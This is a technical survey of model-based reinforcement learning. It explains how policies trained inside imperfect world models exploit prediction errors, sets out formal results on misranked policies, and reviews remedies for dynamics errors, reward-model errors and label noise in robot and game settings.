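Random play scores 210, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. Exploitation was only part of the cause. At temperature 0.10 the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any policy would have scored well there. The disappearing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, because the controller's own movements caused the error.

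Randomness helps because an exploit often needs a precise sequence of predicted states, which a noisy model doesn't reliably produce. But too much randomness makes the task too hard to learn, as the last row suggests. Scores in the model can't be used to find the best temperature, because they only fall as the temperature rises. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify it only by playing the real game, and a team that trains entirely inside the model can't run that test until training is over.

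### Policies ranked in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition of model exploitation. Write J_f(π) for the return of policy π under the true dynamics and J_f̂(π) for its return under the model, with the same reward in both. The model is *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

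J_f(π) > J_f(π′) and J_f̂(π′) > J_f̂(π).

Policy π has the higher return in reality, but π′ has the higher return in the model. The definition depends only on the order of the returns, not on the size of the gap. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and two actions, the model mixes the true transition probabilities with 30% uniformly random jumps. Its predictions are clearly wrong, but it still ranks policies correctly if they differ only in how often they choose the first action, because choosing that action more often raises the return both in reality and in the model.

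The main theorem shows that misranked pairs exist in any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, meaning a region in which every action probability can change slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. The only exceptions are when the real or the imagined return is the same for every policy in the set, or when the two returns rank all the policies identically. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not rule out misranked pairs, because those sets also contain open subsets.

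The proof compares two gradients at each policy, one for the real return and one for the imagined return. If they point in different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. Suppose the real gradient is (1, 0) and the imagined one is (1, 0.1), an angle of about 6 degrees. A small step in the direction (−0.05, 1) lowers the real return and raises the imagined one, so the policies before and after the step are a misranked pair. If the gradients are exactly opposite, any small step that raises one return lowers the other.

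In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way throughout the region. With finitely many states and actions, the real and imagined returns are each a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions align in one small region, they align everywhere. Because the policies with a given real return also form a connected set, they all have the same imagined return. The imagined return therefore depends only on the real one and rises with it. The model then ranks all policies correctly, which is one of the exceptions.

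### Existence is not yet harm

The theorem proves that a misranked pair exists, but not that training will end at the worse policy or that the difference matters. In the example with gradients 6 degrees apart, a small training step along the imagined gradient (1, 0.1) raises the real return almost as fast as possible. A small step lowers the real return only if the angle between the gradients exceeds 90 degrees, but a misranked pair exists whenever the gradients differ.

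Policy optimisation tends to exploit model errors late in training. For example, a policy might have one adjustable number θ, a real return of 1 − (θ − 1)² and an imagined return of 1 − (θ − 1.5)². Training starts at θ = 0 and increases θ until the imagined return peaks at θ = 1.5. The real return rises from 0 to 1 at θ = 1, then falls to 0.75. Training has exploited the model's error, but the final policy is still far better than the initial one. With larger errors, the fall in real return can cancel the earlier gain.

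The proof also relies on policies that are arbitrarily close together, which does not apply to an engineer choosing among ten saved policies. A world model ranks those policies correctly if its error in each return is less than half the smallest difference between their real returns. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reports that a guarantee known for wrong rewards on finite policy sets does not carry over to wrong dynamics. But its counterexample is harmless in practice, because every possible dynamics model ranks the three policies in it correctly. One policy always earns the full reward, one never earns any and one falls in between.

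The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and the paper leaves continuous ones to later work. The argument about small steps applies whenever both returns have gradients, including for a robot policy with adjustable network weights. But the result that rules out every case except a perfect ranking has not been proved for continuous states and actions.

### A safe horizon

Since small misrankings are unavoidable, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance. A model is *ε-exploitable* if it and reality rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Whether this can happen depends on δ, the largest share of probability that f̂ assigns to the wrong next states, taken over all states and actions. (It is half the ε_T of the simulation lemma.) With rewards between 0 and 1, no pair exceeds the tolerance as long as the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 −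 γ), is at most

H_safe = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H_safe = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.909. The highest possible return is then 11, so the tolerance ε is one eleventh of the highest possible return.

If a pair exceeded the tolerance, the return gaps of its two policies would add up to more than 2ε, so at least one gap would be larger than ε. The tight simulation lemma of Lobel and Parr rules this out at H_safe, the horizon at which the lemma's limit on every return gap equals ε.

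A variant of Lobel and Parr's two-state example, where only state 1 gives a reward, reaches the limit. In reality, action A keeps the agent in state 1, while action B has a 1% chance of sending it permanently to state 2. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A earns 11 in reality and 10 in the model, while always choosing B earns 10 in reality and 11 in the model. Training in the model therefore selects B, which earns 1 less than A in reality. This loss is larger at longer horizons.

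The requirement becomes severe at the discount factors used in practice. Dreamer 3's γ of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. For a tolerance of 1, f̂ may misplace at most about one part in 110,000 of the probability. Even if the tolerance is again one eleventh of the highest return, the limit is about one part in 3,300. A lower γ relaxes this, but the guarantee covers only returns computed with that γ, and a policy trained that way neglects distant rewards.

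The guarantee is also hard to use because δ, like ε_dyn, is a maximum that no test set can measure. A single untested action that f̂ gets completely wrong makes δ equal to 1, which reduces the safe horizon to 1 + ε steps even if no policy would use that action. The actual misranking may be much smaller than the formula allows. In two exploitable examples with a highest return of 10, the largest misrankings were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with limits of 8.79 and 8.52 from the formula. The formula is more useful as a rule of thumb that the largest possible misranking grows roughly with δ times the square of the effective horizon.

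### A box that jumps into the hand

Policies exploit modern video models in much the same way. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it. They first trained their dynamics model, a 1.4-billion-parameter video generator, on 16.5 hours of unstructured play with the real robot. Episodes in the model lasted 64 steps, with no return to real observations.

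The policy exploited the dynamics model in two ways. In one, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it without being touched. Both avoid the difficult part of the task, which is making contact with the handle.

Amigo and colleagues used these failures to repair the model. They ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, where the exploits don't work, and recorded what happened. They then fine-tuned the dynamics model on all the data collected so far, with a new reward model each time, and searched for exploits again. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings, for a total of 20.9 hours. After the repair, the box no longer jumped or drifted towards the hand in rollouts.

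The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot. A policy that imitated demonstrations lifted it in 7 of 10, so this result alone doesn't show an advantage. It also doesn't show how much the repairs contributed, because they were evaluated by comparing images of rollouts before and after, without measuring success rates. The images show that targeted data removed these particular errors.

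The procedure is efficient because the exploiting policy leads the robot to the states where the model errs in the policy's favour, which random play might take much longer to reach. But a policy known to rely on false physics has to run on real hardware. That is acceptable for a robot reaching towards a box, but less so for a car in traffic. One round also fixes only the exploits that training has found so far, and the next may find others.

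### When demonstrations teach the model to expect success

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared video models of a robot arm trained on human demonstrations with models trained on the robot's own play. The exploitation there can be traced to the training data. To produce the play data, a vision-language model proposed tasks and an existing robot policy attempted them, for up to eight hours without supervision. Demonstrations mostly show tasks going well, while the play recordings contain many missed grasps, slips and collisions.

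Yin and colleagues compared predicted frames with real ones on more than 500 test clips, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look (lower is better). Each model in the table learned from six hours of data.

| Type of clip | Trained on demonstrations | Trained on robot play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.074 |

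The two models would have scored almost the same on a test of successful attempts. The difference appears only on failed attempts, where the most common mistake of models trained without the play data was to predict success. A policy can exploit that mistake by making an approximate grasp that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned a weak policy, trained on fewer than ten demonstrations, inside each type of model. Fine-tuning in the demonstration-trained model gave smaller improvements and became unstable, which they attribute to the policy trying to "hack" the model where it misidentified failures. Success on the real robot also fell. Fine-tuning in the play-trained model raised real success by up to 65%, and the policy learned to recover from mistakes, for example by scooping up an object. The paper reports the 65% once as a gain over the policy before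 fine-tuning and once as a gain over fine-tuning in the other model, so the baseline is unclear.

The comparison covers two tasks, and the full play dataset was larger, at 30 hours against 6 hours of demonstrations. But the play-trained model was better on failures even with equal amounts of data. The reward came from the same simple progress estimate in both cases, so the dynamics model is the more likely cause of the difference.

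Broad data alone does not guarantee an accurate model. When Yin and colleagues used their models to predict the success rates of 18 policies, a model trained on undirected human play did worst. They suspect that the variety in its data did not match what the policies do. Its predictions still correlated well with real success rates, at 0.88, but all 18 policies had learned from demonstrations, so none had been trained in a way that could exploit the model's errors.

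### Penalties for uncertainty

If more real data is unavailable, training can still avoid the regions where f̂ is likely to be wrong. The usual way to identify them is with an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately on the same recordings. The models' predictions should agree where the data determines the answer and tend to diverge elsewhere, so the size of their disagreement, u(s, a), serves as an estimate of uncertainty.

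Two methods from 2020 established this approach for offline training. As Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) summarise them in *RENEW*, MOPO lowers the imagined return where the ensemble disagrees, and MOReL stops a rollout once the uncertainty passes a threshold. A penalty of this kind replaces the reward with

r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where λ sets its strength. If the total penalty on a policy is always at least as large as the amount by which the model overestimates its return, the penalised return is a lower limit on the real one. Maximising it is then safe, though possibly too cautious.

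Suppose one policy has a return of 0.6 in both the model and reality, while a second exploits model errors and has a return of 0.9 in the model but 0.1 in reality. Each policy's model return is reduced by a penalty for ensemble disagreement. The first policy stays close to the recorded data, so its penalty is 0.05 and its penalised return is 0.55. If the ensemble members disagree strongly about the second policy, with a penalty of 0.5, its penalised return is 0.4 and the optimiser selects the first policy. If they disagree only slightly, with a penalty of 0.1, its penalised return is 0.8 and the optimiser selects the second.

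The second outcome can occur because members of an ensemble share their training data. If every recording of a closing gripper ends with a lifted object, every member may predict a lifted object. Their disagreement then measures how much the predictions depend on random differences between training runs, and does not reveal an error they all share. Policy training makes this worse because it now favours policies for which the model is wrong and the estimated uncertainty is also low.

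Amigo and colleagues measured how badly an uncertainty estimate can fail, using repeated samples from one model instead of an ensemble. On 64 test trajectories, they compared the spread of eight sampled futures with the actual prediction error. The ratio of spread to error was 0.275 for a small recurrent model of the Dreamer type, which they call "confidently wrong". Policies trained on that model's rollouts failed all 10 attempts on each of three robot tasks. The ratio for the large video model was 0.665, so its samples also differed less from one another than from what really happened.

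A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. In the drawer task, it may rule out a better way to pull the handle because nobody has recorded it. Choosing λ therefore means balancing exploitation against missed improvement. The best value depends on how well u tracks the real error, which is difficult to check offline.

### Discarding unreliable rollouts

A program can discard doubtful rollouts instead of lowering the reward. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) add a small ensemble to Dreamer 3 to identify where its predictions are reliable. Uncertainty normally grows along a rollout, so a fixed threshold would mostly remove late steps. To avoid this, they keep a running mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of the uncertainty at each step t, and flag a state if its uncertainty exceeds μₜ + βσₜ, where β sets the sensitivity. If the flagged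 share of a rollout reaches a set limit, the program discards the whole rollout before it updates the policy and the critic.

The agent also receives a small bonus for the same uncertainty, whereas MOPO penalises it. The agent continues to act in the real environment, so its visits to uncertain states produce recordings that improve f̂. The filter is meant to let the agent explore the edge of the reliable region while keeping the worst predictions out of training. The bonus would make little sense in purely offline training, because it would draw the policy to uncertain states where no new data could correct the model.

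On a simulated highway, after 100,000 training steps, the method earned a reward of 476 and drove 502 metres, compared with 375 and 391 metres for Dreamer 3. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but crash intensity per metre was about equal, so the longer drives may explain the higher total. The comparison tests the bonus and the filter together, so the gain in reward could come from better data, cleaner rollouts, or both.

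Like a penalty, the filter depends on the ensemble, and its threshold is relative to a running mean. If the policy gradually drifts into a region where all rollouts are unreliable, the mean rises too and the filter flags few of them. Discarding a rollout only removes it from the gradient, whereas a penalty lowers the probability of the behaviour that produced it.

### Repairing the dynamics from human judgements

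People can often see that a predicted transition is impossible even if they could not perform the task themselves. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy use this in *RENEW* to repair a dynamics model without new recordings of the environment. A person sees two short rollouts and chooses the more physically realistic one. Training then adjusts f̂ so that the chosen rollout becomes more probable relative to the other. If ℓ(σ) is the log-probability that f̂ assigns to the transitions in a rollout σ, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ is

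P(σ₀ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀))).

A person's choice between rollouts can depend on the question they are asked. In a maze, a rollout that passes through a wall reaches the goal sooner. A person asked which rollout does the task better may choose it and so reinforce the exploit, but will reject it if asked which is more realistic.

Each comparison provides little information because it records only a choice between two options. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that learning simple dynamics from scratch required about a million comparisons to match the error achieved with roughly 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and requests comparisons mainly for states where an ensemble's predictions differ.

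In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 targeted comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number starting from randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. The advantage was smaller in 20 × 20 mazes, at 94.9% for targeted comparisons and 93.2% for random ones. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons from random states made the model slightly worse, while targeted comparisons improved it.

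These are favourable conditions. A 10 × 10 maze with four possible moves has at most 400 combinations of position and move, so 1,600 comparisons is plenty. The answers also came from a program that knew the true dynamics and made no mistakes, rather than from people. Human raters would probably notice a box that jumps into a hand, but not a drawer that slides with slightly too little friction, and a policy can exploit both errors.

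The *RENEW* experiments measure prediction error and uncertainty, but not whether a policy trained in the repaired model does better in reality. It may not, because RENEW asks raters about random actions taken from states where the ensemble disagrees strongly. Raters may therefore never see an error that all ensemble members share, or one that only a carefully optimised sequence of actions reaches. Amigo and colleagues' procedure finds such errors because it lets the policy search for them first. Showing raters rollouts from a policy that exploits the model's errors would combine the two methods and avoid running that policy on the robot, but the *RENEW* experiments do not test this.

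## Reward-model error on imagined states

Even a perfect reward model r̂ can give an imagined step the wrong score, because it scores the state that the dynamics model f̂ predicted, which may differ from what would really have happened. Suppose the gripper slips off the handle and the real drawer stays shut. If f̂ predicts an open drawer and r̂ gives it a reward of 1, the score is right for the predicted image, and the error comes from the dynamics model. If f̂ correctly predicts a shut drawer and r̂ still gives it a 1, the error comes from the reward model. Training rewards the bad grasp in both cases, but more reward labels can only help with the second error, while the first has to be corrected by improving the dynamics model.

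### How the two errors grow with the horizon

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, bound both errors for a fixed list of actions. Most of the paper concerns world models whose state is a network, such as a set of software tools that call each other, but an appendix treats the ordinary kind. If the rollout starts from the correct state, the error in the score at step k is at most

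L_r̂ dₖ + ε_rew

where dₖ is the distance between the real and the imagined state, and L_r̂ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward model. The reward model's own error is at most ε_rew at each step. If the Lipschitz constant L of f̂ is 1, state errors add up, so dₖ can reach k times the one-step error ε_dyn. Without discounting, the return gap over H steps is then at most

L_r̂ ε_dyn H(H − 1)/2 + ε_rew H.

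The reward model's largest contribution to the return gap grows linearly with the horizon, and the dynamics model's grows quadratically. The table gives each contribution as a multiple of that model's one-step error, assuming L_r̂ = 1.

| Source of error | 5 steps | 16 steps | 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 5 | 16 | 50 |
| Dynamics model, L = 0.8 | 8 | 56 | 225 |
| Dynamics model, L = 1 | 10 | 120 | 1,225 |
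| Dynamics model, L = 1.2 | 12 | 357 | about 227,000 |

The dynamics model's part of the error grows quadratically when L equals 1. If L is below 1, it eventually grows linearly, as the reward model's part does, though faster in this example. If L is above 1, it grows exponentially.

In Lemma 1, Timor and colleagues measure ε_rew at the imagined state, while Song and Cai measure it at the real one, where a team can collect labels. Measuring at the real state only moves the difficulty to L_r̂, because a network that fits every recorded state may still change steeply just outside the recordings, which would make L_r̂ large.

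### Scoring states that cannot occur

Some imagined states are impossible, such as a video frame in which the drawer handle has half merged with the gripper. No recording contains such a state, and the true reward r is undefined there, so it is unclear what score would be correct.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this problem with Shooter, a simple video game in which a ship fires bullets at three targets. The player loses 1 point per shot and gains 10 for a hit, or 20 for a hit in the middle of a target. The shape of the explosion shows which kind of hit it was. The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small patch around it. For some pixels the patch is too small to include the approaching bullet, so the model produces explosions with the wrong shape. A reward function based on the real explosion shapes is correct for every screen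 the game can produce, but it gives no reward for a perfect shot in this model.

The most useful score for the deformed explosion is 20, because the game would have paid 20 for that shot. Talvitie therefore trains the reward model on states that the dynamics model generates. The program runs the same actions in the game and in f̂, side by side, and labels each imagined state with the reward that the game paid at that step. This training reduces the *hallucinated reward error*,

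|r(sₜ, aₜ) − r̂(ŝₜ, aₜ)|.

Talvitie proves that the discounted sum of this error, averaged over rollouts, bounds the return gap. The bound has no separate term for dynamics error, because a wrong state doesn't affect the return if its predicted reward is right. The more common bound adds the largest possible reward for every wrong state and is never tighter.

The experiments tested planning rather than policy training. Before each move, the program ran 50 random rollouts of 20 steps for every available action and chose the action with the best average return. With the small patch, planning failed when it used the hand-written reward function, even after Talvitie had trained the dynamics model to recover from its own errors. With that dynamics model, planning did poorly when the reward model was trained on real screens, but about as well as with a perfect world model when the reward model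 was trained on imagined screens. The choice of reward model mattered much less when the patch was large enough for perfect predictions.

Talvitie's proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a "blind" policy, whose actions do not depend on the state. Policies trained in imagination are not blind. In Nan Jiang's two-step environment, the false model always leads to a state where both actions earn 1/2. This is the correct average return for every blind policy, so the model is wrong only about policies whose actions depend on the state. Such a policy also breaks the pairing, since it may choose different actions in the game and in the model. A practical substitute is to replay recorded actions in f̂ and attach the recorded rewards, but this covers only actions that someone has tried.

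The method also can't recover a distinction that f̂ has lost. If f̂ predicts the same open drawer after good and bad grasps, some of the identical images are labeled 1 and others 0, so r̂ learns a value in between. The predicted reward is still too high for the bad grasp and too low for the good one. Every change to f̂ also changes the imagined states, so the reward model must be retrained each time.

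Talvitie thought the theorem supported the more radical approach of training the dynamics model only to predict rewards, which researchers were already pursuing in 2017. MuZero uses this approach and has the weakness that Nan Jiang describes.

### Why sparse rewards go missing

Predicted reward can also disappear where f̂ predicts the states well. A *sparse* reward is zero at almost every step, as when the drawer task gives a reward of 1 only at the moment the drawer opens. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) suggests that the usual squared-error loss discourages r̂ from predicting such rewards at all. If r̂ predicts the 1 a single step early, it is wrong at two steps and the loss is 2. If it predicts 0 throughout, it is wrong at one step and the loss is 1. Predicting a 1 at a single step therefore lowers the expected loss only if that step is right more than half the time.

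Strictly, the best prediction is small but not zero. If the reward is equally likely to fall on any of n steps, the loss is lowest when r̂ predicts 1/n at each of them, which still adds up to the correct total. But the improvement is slight. For n = 10, the loss falls only from 1 to 0.9, so training pushes only weakly towards the better prediction, and r̂ sees few examples of the reward in the first place. (Dreamer 3 does not minimise squared error directly. It predicts probabilities for a range of reward values and uses their average, which shrinks in the same way when the timing is uncertain.)

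Lee and colleagues found that Dreamer 3's reward model missed most of the sparse rewards in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. On a simulated desk where a robot had to complete three jobs in order, the reward model did not reliably detect the end of the second job, and the policy got stuck after the first. In an earthmoving task, the reward model missed the reward for dumping rocks into a truck, and the policy often dropped them outside it.

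One remedy is to spread each recorded reward over neighbouring steps, keeping its total, before training the reward model, so that a slightly mistimed prediction has a lower loss than predicting no reward. For example, if a reward of 1 becomes 0.2 at each of five steps, predicting the same pattern one step early gives a total squared error of 0.08, compared with 0.2 for predicting zero throughout.

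Smoothing rewards forwards and backwards in time clearly improved Dreamer 3 on the desk and earthmoving tasks and on a task where a robot hand turns a block. It made little difference on two standard benchmarks where rewards are easier to predict. An ablation on the desk task tested a simpler explanation, that r̂ trains on too few examples of sparse rewards. Sampling a sequence with such a reward half the time helped, but the agent still learned more slowly than with smoothing.

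In Crafter, however, smoothing made r̂ predict the reward correctly more often for 15 of 19 achievements, but policies trained with smoothing in both directions did worse than those trained without smoothing. Lee and colleagues suspect false positives, because r̂ has to predict part of the reward before the event and may predict rewards for events that never happen. Their accuracy measure would not detect false positives, since it counts only the actual rewards that r̂ predicts at the right steps. Spreading rewards only to later steps avoids the problem, and they prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged if the state includes the history. They have no such guarantee for smoothing in both directions.

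Smoothing may also help because it moves part of a reward to earlier steps, closer to the actions that earned it, which makes learning easier even with a perfect reward model. The ablation is more direct evidence of a prediction problem because it leaves the rewards unchanged, although it also trains the dynamics model more on those moments.

### Judging whole attempts

Some recent robot systems avoid predicting the exact moment of reward. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) generates a video of a complete attempt and uses a classifier to decide whether it succeeded. The classifier is trained on short clips of real attempts. The last clip of each successful attempt is a positive example, while clips from failed attempts and earlier clips from successful ones are negative. Negative clips from a successful attempt never overlap with the positive one, so training doesn't penalise the classifier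 for recognising success a few frames early. Each batch contains balanced numbers of positive and negative clips, which deals with the shortage of examples that Lee and colleagues tested.

The classifier slides along the video of an imagined attempt, scoring each clip, and the attempt counts as a success if any clip passes a threshold. The timing of the success no longer matters, but a single false positive is enough to reward a failure. If each of 30 clips had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, 26% of failed attempts would count as successes. Neighbouring clips look alike, so the figure would be lower for an ordinary policy, but training favours whatever behaviour produces false positives. Talvitie's problem also remains, because the classifier learns only from real video but judges generated video.

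Zhu and colleagues argue that short rollouts make an accurate reward hard to define and encourage the policy to exploit the reward. Judging complete attempts avoids these problems but requires generating hundreds of frames, over which the video model can drift. They train the video model on the policy's own attempts so that it also learns to depict failure. The policy learns by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts from the same starting state and makes the actions in the better ones more probable. If all the attempts in a group are judged the same, the comparison provides no signal, so the program discards the group and samples again.

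### When a false image becomes a false success

An accurate success classifier cannot correct errors in the generated video. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) shows a case in which the video model generates a successful grasp, but the same actions fail on the real robot. Any classifier that judges the generated frames correctly will report a success.

WoVR counters this problem mainly by reducing dynamics errors. It starts some rollouts from recorded states near the critical moment, especially states where the current policy has failed. As in MBPO, this leaves less time for errors to build up. Partway through training, WoVR also runs the improved policy in the real environment and retrains the video model on the new recordings. The choice of reward model seems to matter less. Jiang and colleagues compared a small image network that reports only success or failure with a vision-language model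 that gives a reward throughout the attempt. The policies performed about equally well, and the small network was much faster.

The WoVR paper compares its method with WMPO on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks grouped into suites of ten, using a policy that had learned from one demonstration per task. Each method had 2,500 real-environment attempts per suite for training its video model. On the suite with the longest tasks, imitation alone succeeded 13.8% of the time, WMPO did no better, and WoVR reached 35.8%. On a real Franka arm, average success over three tasks was 51% for imitation, 65% for WMPO and 80% for WoVR, with 30 trials per task. WoVR also uses a different video model, so these comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from fewer false successes.

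Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the false image in the rollout but reduce its reward. They replay recorded actions through the video model and compare the generated frames with what really happened, much as Talvitie pairs imagined and real states. They use the comparison to train a separate network that estimates how unreliable a new piece of video is. Its training target combines four measures, covering visual similarity, depth, motion and image quality. The network's estimate H lies between 0 and 1, and the adjusted reward is

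(1 − αH) · R

where R is the reward model's score and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Because GRPO compares attempts with one another, a small penalty may not be enough to discourage a false success. Take a group of eight attempts with two genuine successes (H = 0.1), two false successes (H = 0.8) and four failures. With α = 0.3, their rewards are 0.97, 0.76 and 0, and the group average is 0.43. The false successes are above average, so training makes their actions more probable. With α = 1, the rewards are 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and the false successes fall below the average of 0.275, so training discourages them. If every success in a group is false and has the same H, the penalty has no effect at any α below 1/H, because it multiplies all the rewards by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides by their spread. The formula also leaves a reward of 0 unchanged, so it never corrects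 an imagined failure that would have succeeded in reality.

In the ablation, the best α was 0.3 on the Object and Spatial suites and 1 on Goal, where Chen and colleagues report that errors build up more along the rollout. An α of 0.1 gave the slowest improvement on all three suites. The table gives average percentage success rates over these suites, from the WoVR and HaWMPO papers.

| Method | WoVR experiments | HaWMPO experiments |
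| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 49.4 | 48.7 |
| WMPO | 63.3 | 56.8 |
| WoVR | 80.8 | 60.9 |
| HaWMPO | not tested | 63.7 |

HaWMPO beats WoVR by 2.8 points, but only against a version of WoVR that never retrains its video model. The two teams' results for WMPO differ by more than that, at 6.5 points. Chen and colleagues also chose α for each suite from the benchmark results, which favours their method, and they report 61.6% for Goal in the main comparison but 66.2% in the ablation. On a real humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for imitation. Penalising unreliable video may well help, but these results are weak evidence that it does.

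*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) extends WoVR to longer tasks by dividing them into stages. Each rollout is short, starts from a recorded state at the beginning of a stage, and has a reward for completing that stage. This makes the reward less sparse and gives the video model less time to drift. The success rate on a four-stage phone-packaging task rose from 30% to 75%. Because the method changes both the rewards and the rollout length, it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

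### Does the larger coefficient decide?

Although the dynamics error has the larger coefficient, the reward error on a sparse-reward task can be as large as the reward itself. Suppose f̂ is off by at most 0.001 at each step, r̂ misses a reward of 1, and L and L_r̂ both equal 1. Over 16 steps, the dynamics error adds at most 0.12 to the return gap, while the missed reward adds 1.

A return gap is also a poor guide to whether training can find a better policy. On the simulated desk, suppose each completed job gives a reward of 1. A policy that completes two jobs has a real return of 2, and a policy that completes one has a return of 1. If r̂ misses the second job, both have an imagined return of 1, and training does not favor the better policy. A dynamics error that lowered both imagined returns by the same amount, however large, would not change which policy training favors.

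Sparse rewards also break the assumption of a finite Lipschitz constant, on which the dynamics coefficient depends. Suppose a drawer counts as open at 30 centimetres. If it really opens 30 centimetres and f̂ predicts 29.9, a perfect reward model gives the imagined drawer no reward. In the bound, the missing reward is a dynamics error, although f̂ was almost right. A reward model that allows for small differences would remove the error without any change to f̂.

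Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data can make several parts of a system fail together. Dreamer's reward model takes as input the same compact representation that the dynamics model predicts. If that representation leaves out whether a latch has caught, f̂ can't predict it and r̂ can't reward it, and improving either model without changing the representation would help little.

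The experiments suggest that which error most limits the policy depends on how the system obtains its reward. Lee and colleagues changed only the reward labels and saw large gains on three tasks, so reward prediction can hold back an agent that must predict a sparse reward at the exact step it occurs. In WoVR, where a classifier detects visible success, two very different reward models led to similar policies. The larger risk there appears to be that the world model generates a convincing video of a successful grasp when the real grasp would have failed.

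## Random noise in reward labels

The effect of label noise on the policy depends on whether the random mistakes change from rollout to rollout. If every imagined rollout gets new labels, the mistakes average out, so more rollouts help. If the labels are used to train a reward model r̂ that then stays fixed, the same mistakes affect every rollout, and only more or better labels help.

### Fresh labels for every rollout

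Suppose people score each step of every imagined rollout directly, without a reward model. The score at step t is r(sₜ, aₜ) + ηₜ, where the noise ηₜ has mean zero and variance σ². Theorem 2 of Timor and colleagues concerns ĝ, the REINFORCE estimate of the policy gradient from K rollouts. Its average is the same as with perfect labels, and the noise adds at most

σ² H W² / (K (1 − γ)²)

to its variance. (ĝ has one component per policy parameter, and its variance here is the sum of the components' variances.)

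The noise doesn't change the average of the gradient estimate ĝ because it only multiplies log-probability gradients. For a given rollout, those gradients are fixed and the noise averages zero, so their product also averages zero.

To see where the variance limit comes from, follow the label at step t. It is part of the return from every step up to t, so its noise multiplies the sum

∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) + γ ∇log π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) + γ² ∇log π(aₜ₋₂ | sₜ₋₂) + …

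If the longest gradient in the rollout has length w, this sum has length at most w(1 + γ + γ² + …) = w/(1 − γ). The variance depends on the square of that length, which gives the factor W²/(1 − γ)², where W² is the average of w² over rollouts. The variances of the H independent label errors in a rollout add up, which gives the factor H. Averaging over K independent rollouts divides the result by K, so halving the typical size of the noise in ĝ takes four times as many rollouts.

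For short rollouts, the limit is far too high. At Dreamer 3's γ of 0.997, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is about 111,000, but the sum above has at most 16 terms in a 16-step rollout. Counting the terms at each step replaces H/(1 − γ)², about 1.8 million, with a value below 1,500.

The limit also requires errors at different steps to be independent. A rater in a generous mood for a whole rollout makes the same error at all H steps, so H² replaces H in the limit. For 16 steps, that is 16 times as much variance, although the errors still average out over rollouts if moods vary.

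The theorem assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the states and actions up to that step. That is enough to keep the average correct, but the proof of the variance limit uses independence from the whole rollout, including later steps. The difference matters when the agent sees its noisy scores during the rollout and reacts to them, because its later actions then depend on the noise, but not when people score rollouts after they finish.

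A critic doesn't remove label noise, because its estimate depends on the state and can't predict a rater's mistake. New labels don't correct errors in f̂.

### Few accurate labels or many cheap ones

A team can reduce the noise in ĝ by paying for better labels or by labelling more rollouts. Let c be the cost of labelling one rollout and σ²(c) the noise variance at that price. A budget B then pays for K = B/c rollouts, and the variance due to noise is proportional to

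σ²(c) / K = c σ²(c) / B.

Corollary 2 of Timor and colleagues therefore reduces the choice to minimising Φ(c) = c σ²(c). They derive this from the loose limit in Theorem 2, but the actual added variance is proportional to σ²/K as well, so the looseness doesn't affect the choice. They work out three cost curves:

- With a power law, σ²(c) = A c^(−m), the function is Φ(c) = A c^(1−m). If m is above 1, doubling the price more than halves the variance, and the most accurate labels are the best buy. If m is below 1, the cheapest labels are.
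- If labels become perfect at a finite price c_max, with σ²(c) = σ₀² (1 − c/c_max), then Φ(c) peaks at half that price and falls to zero at both ends. The team should buy either perfect labels or nearly free ones.
- If no price removes all the noise, with σ²(c) = σ_floor² + A/c, then Φ(c) = σ_floor² c + A. This rises with the price, so the cheapest labels are best.

When m is 1, the price makes no difference. Averaging independent raters gives m = 1, since n raters cost n times as much as one and divide the variance by n.

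The corollary includes only the variance from label noise. Even with perfect labels, ĝ varies from one set of rollouts to the next, and more rollouts reduce that variation too. Including this variation favours cheap labels, which breaks both the tie at m = 1 and the tie between perfect and nearly free labels.

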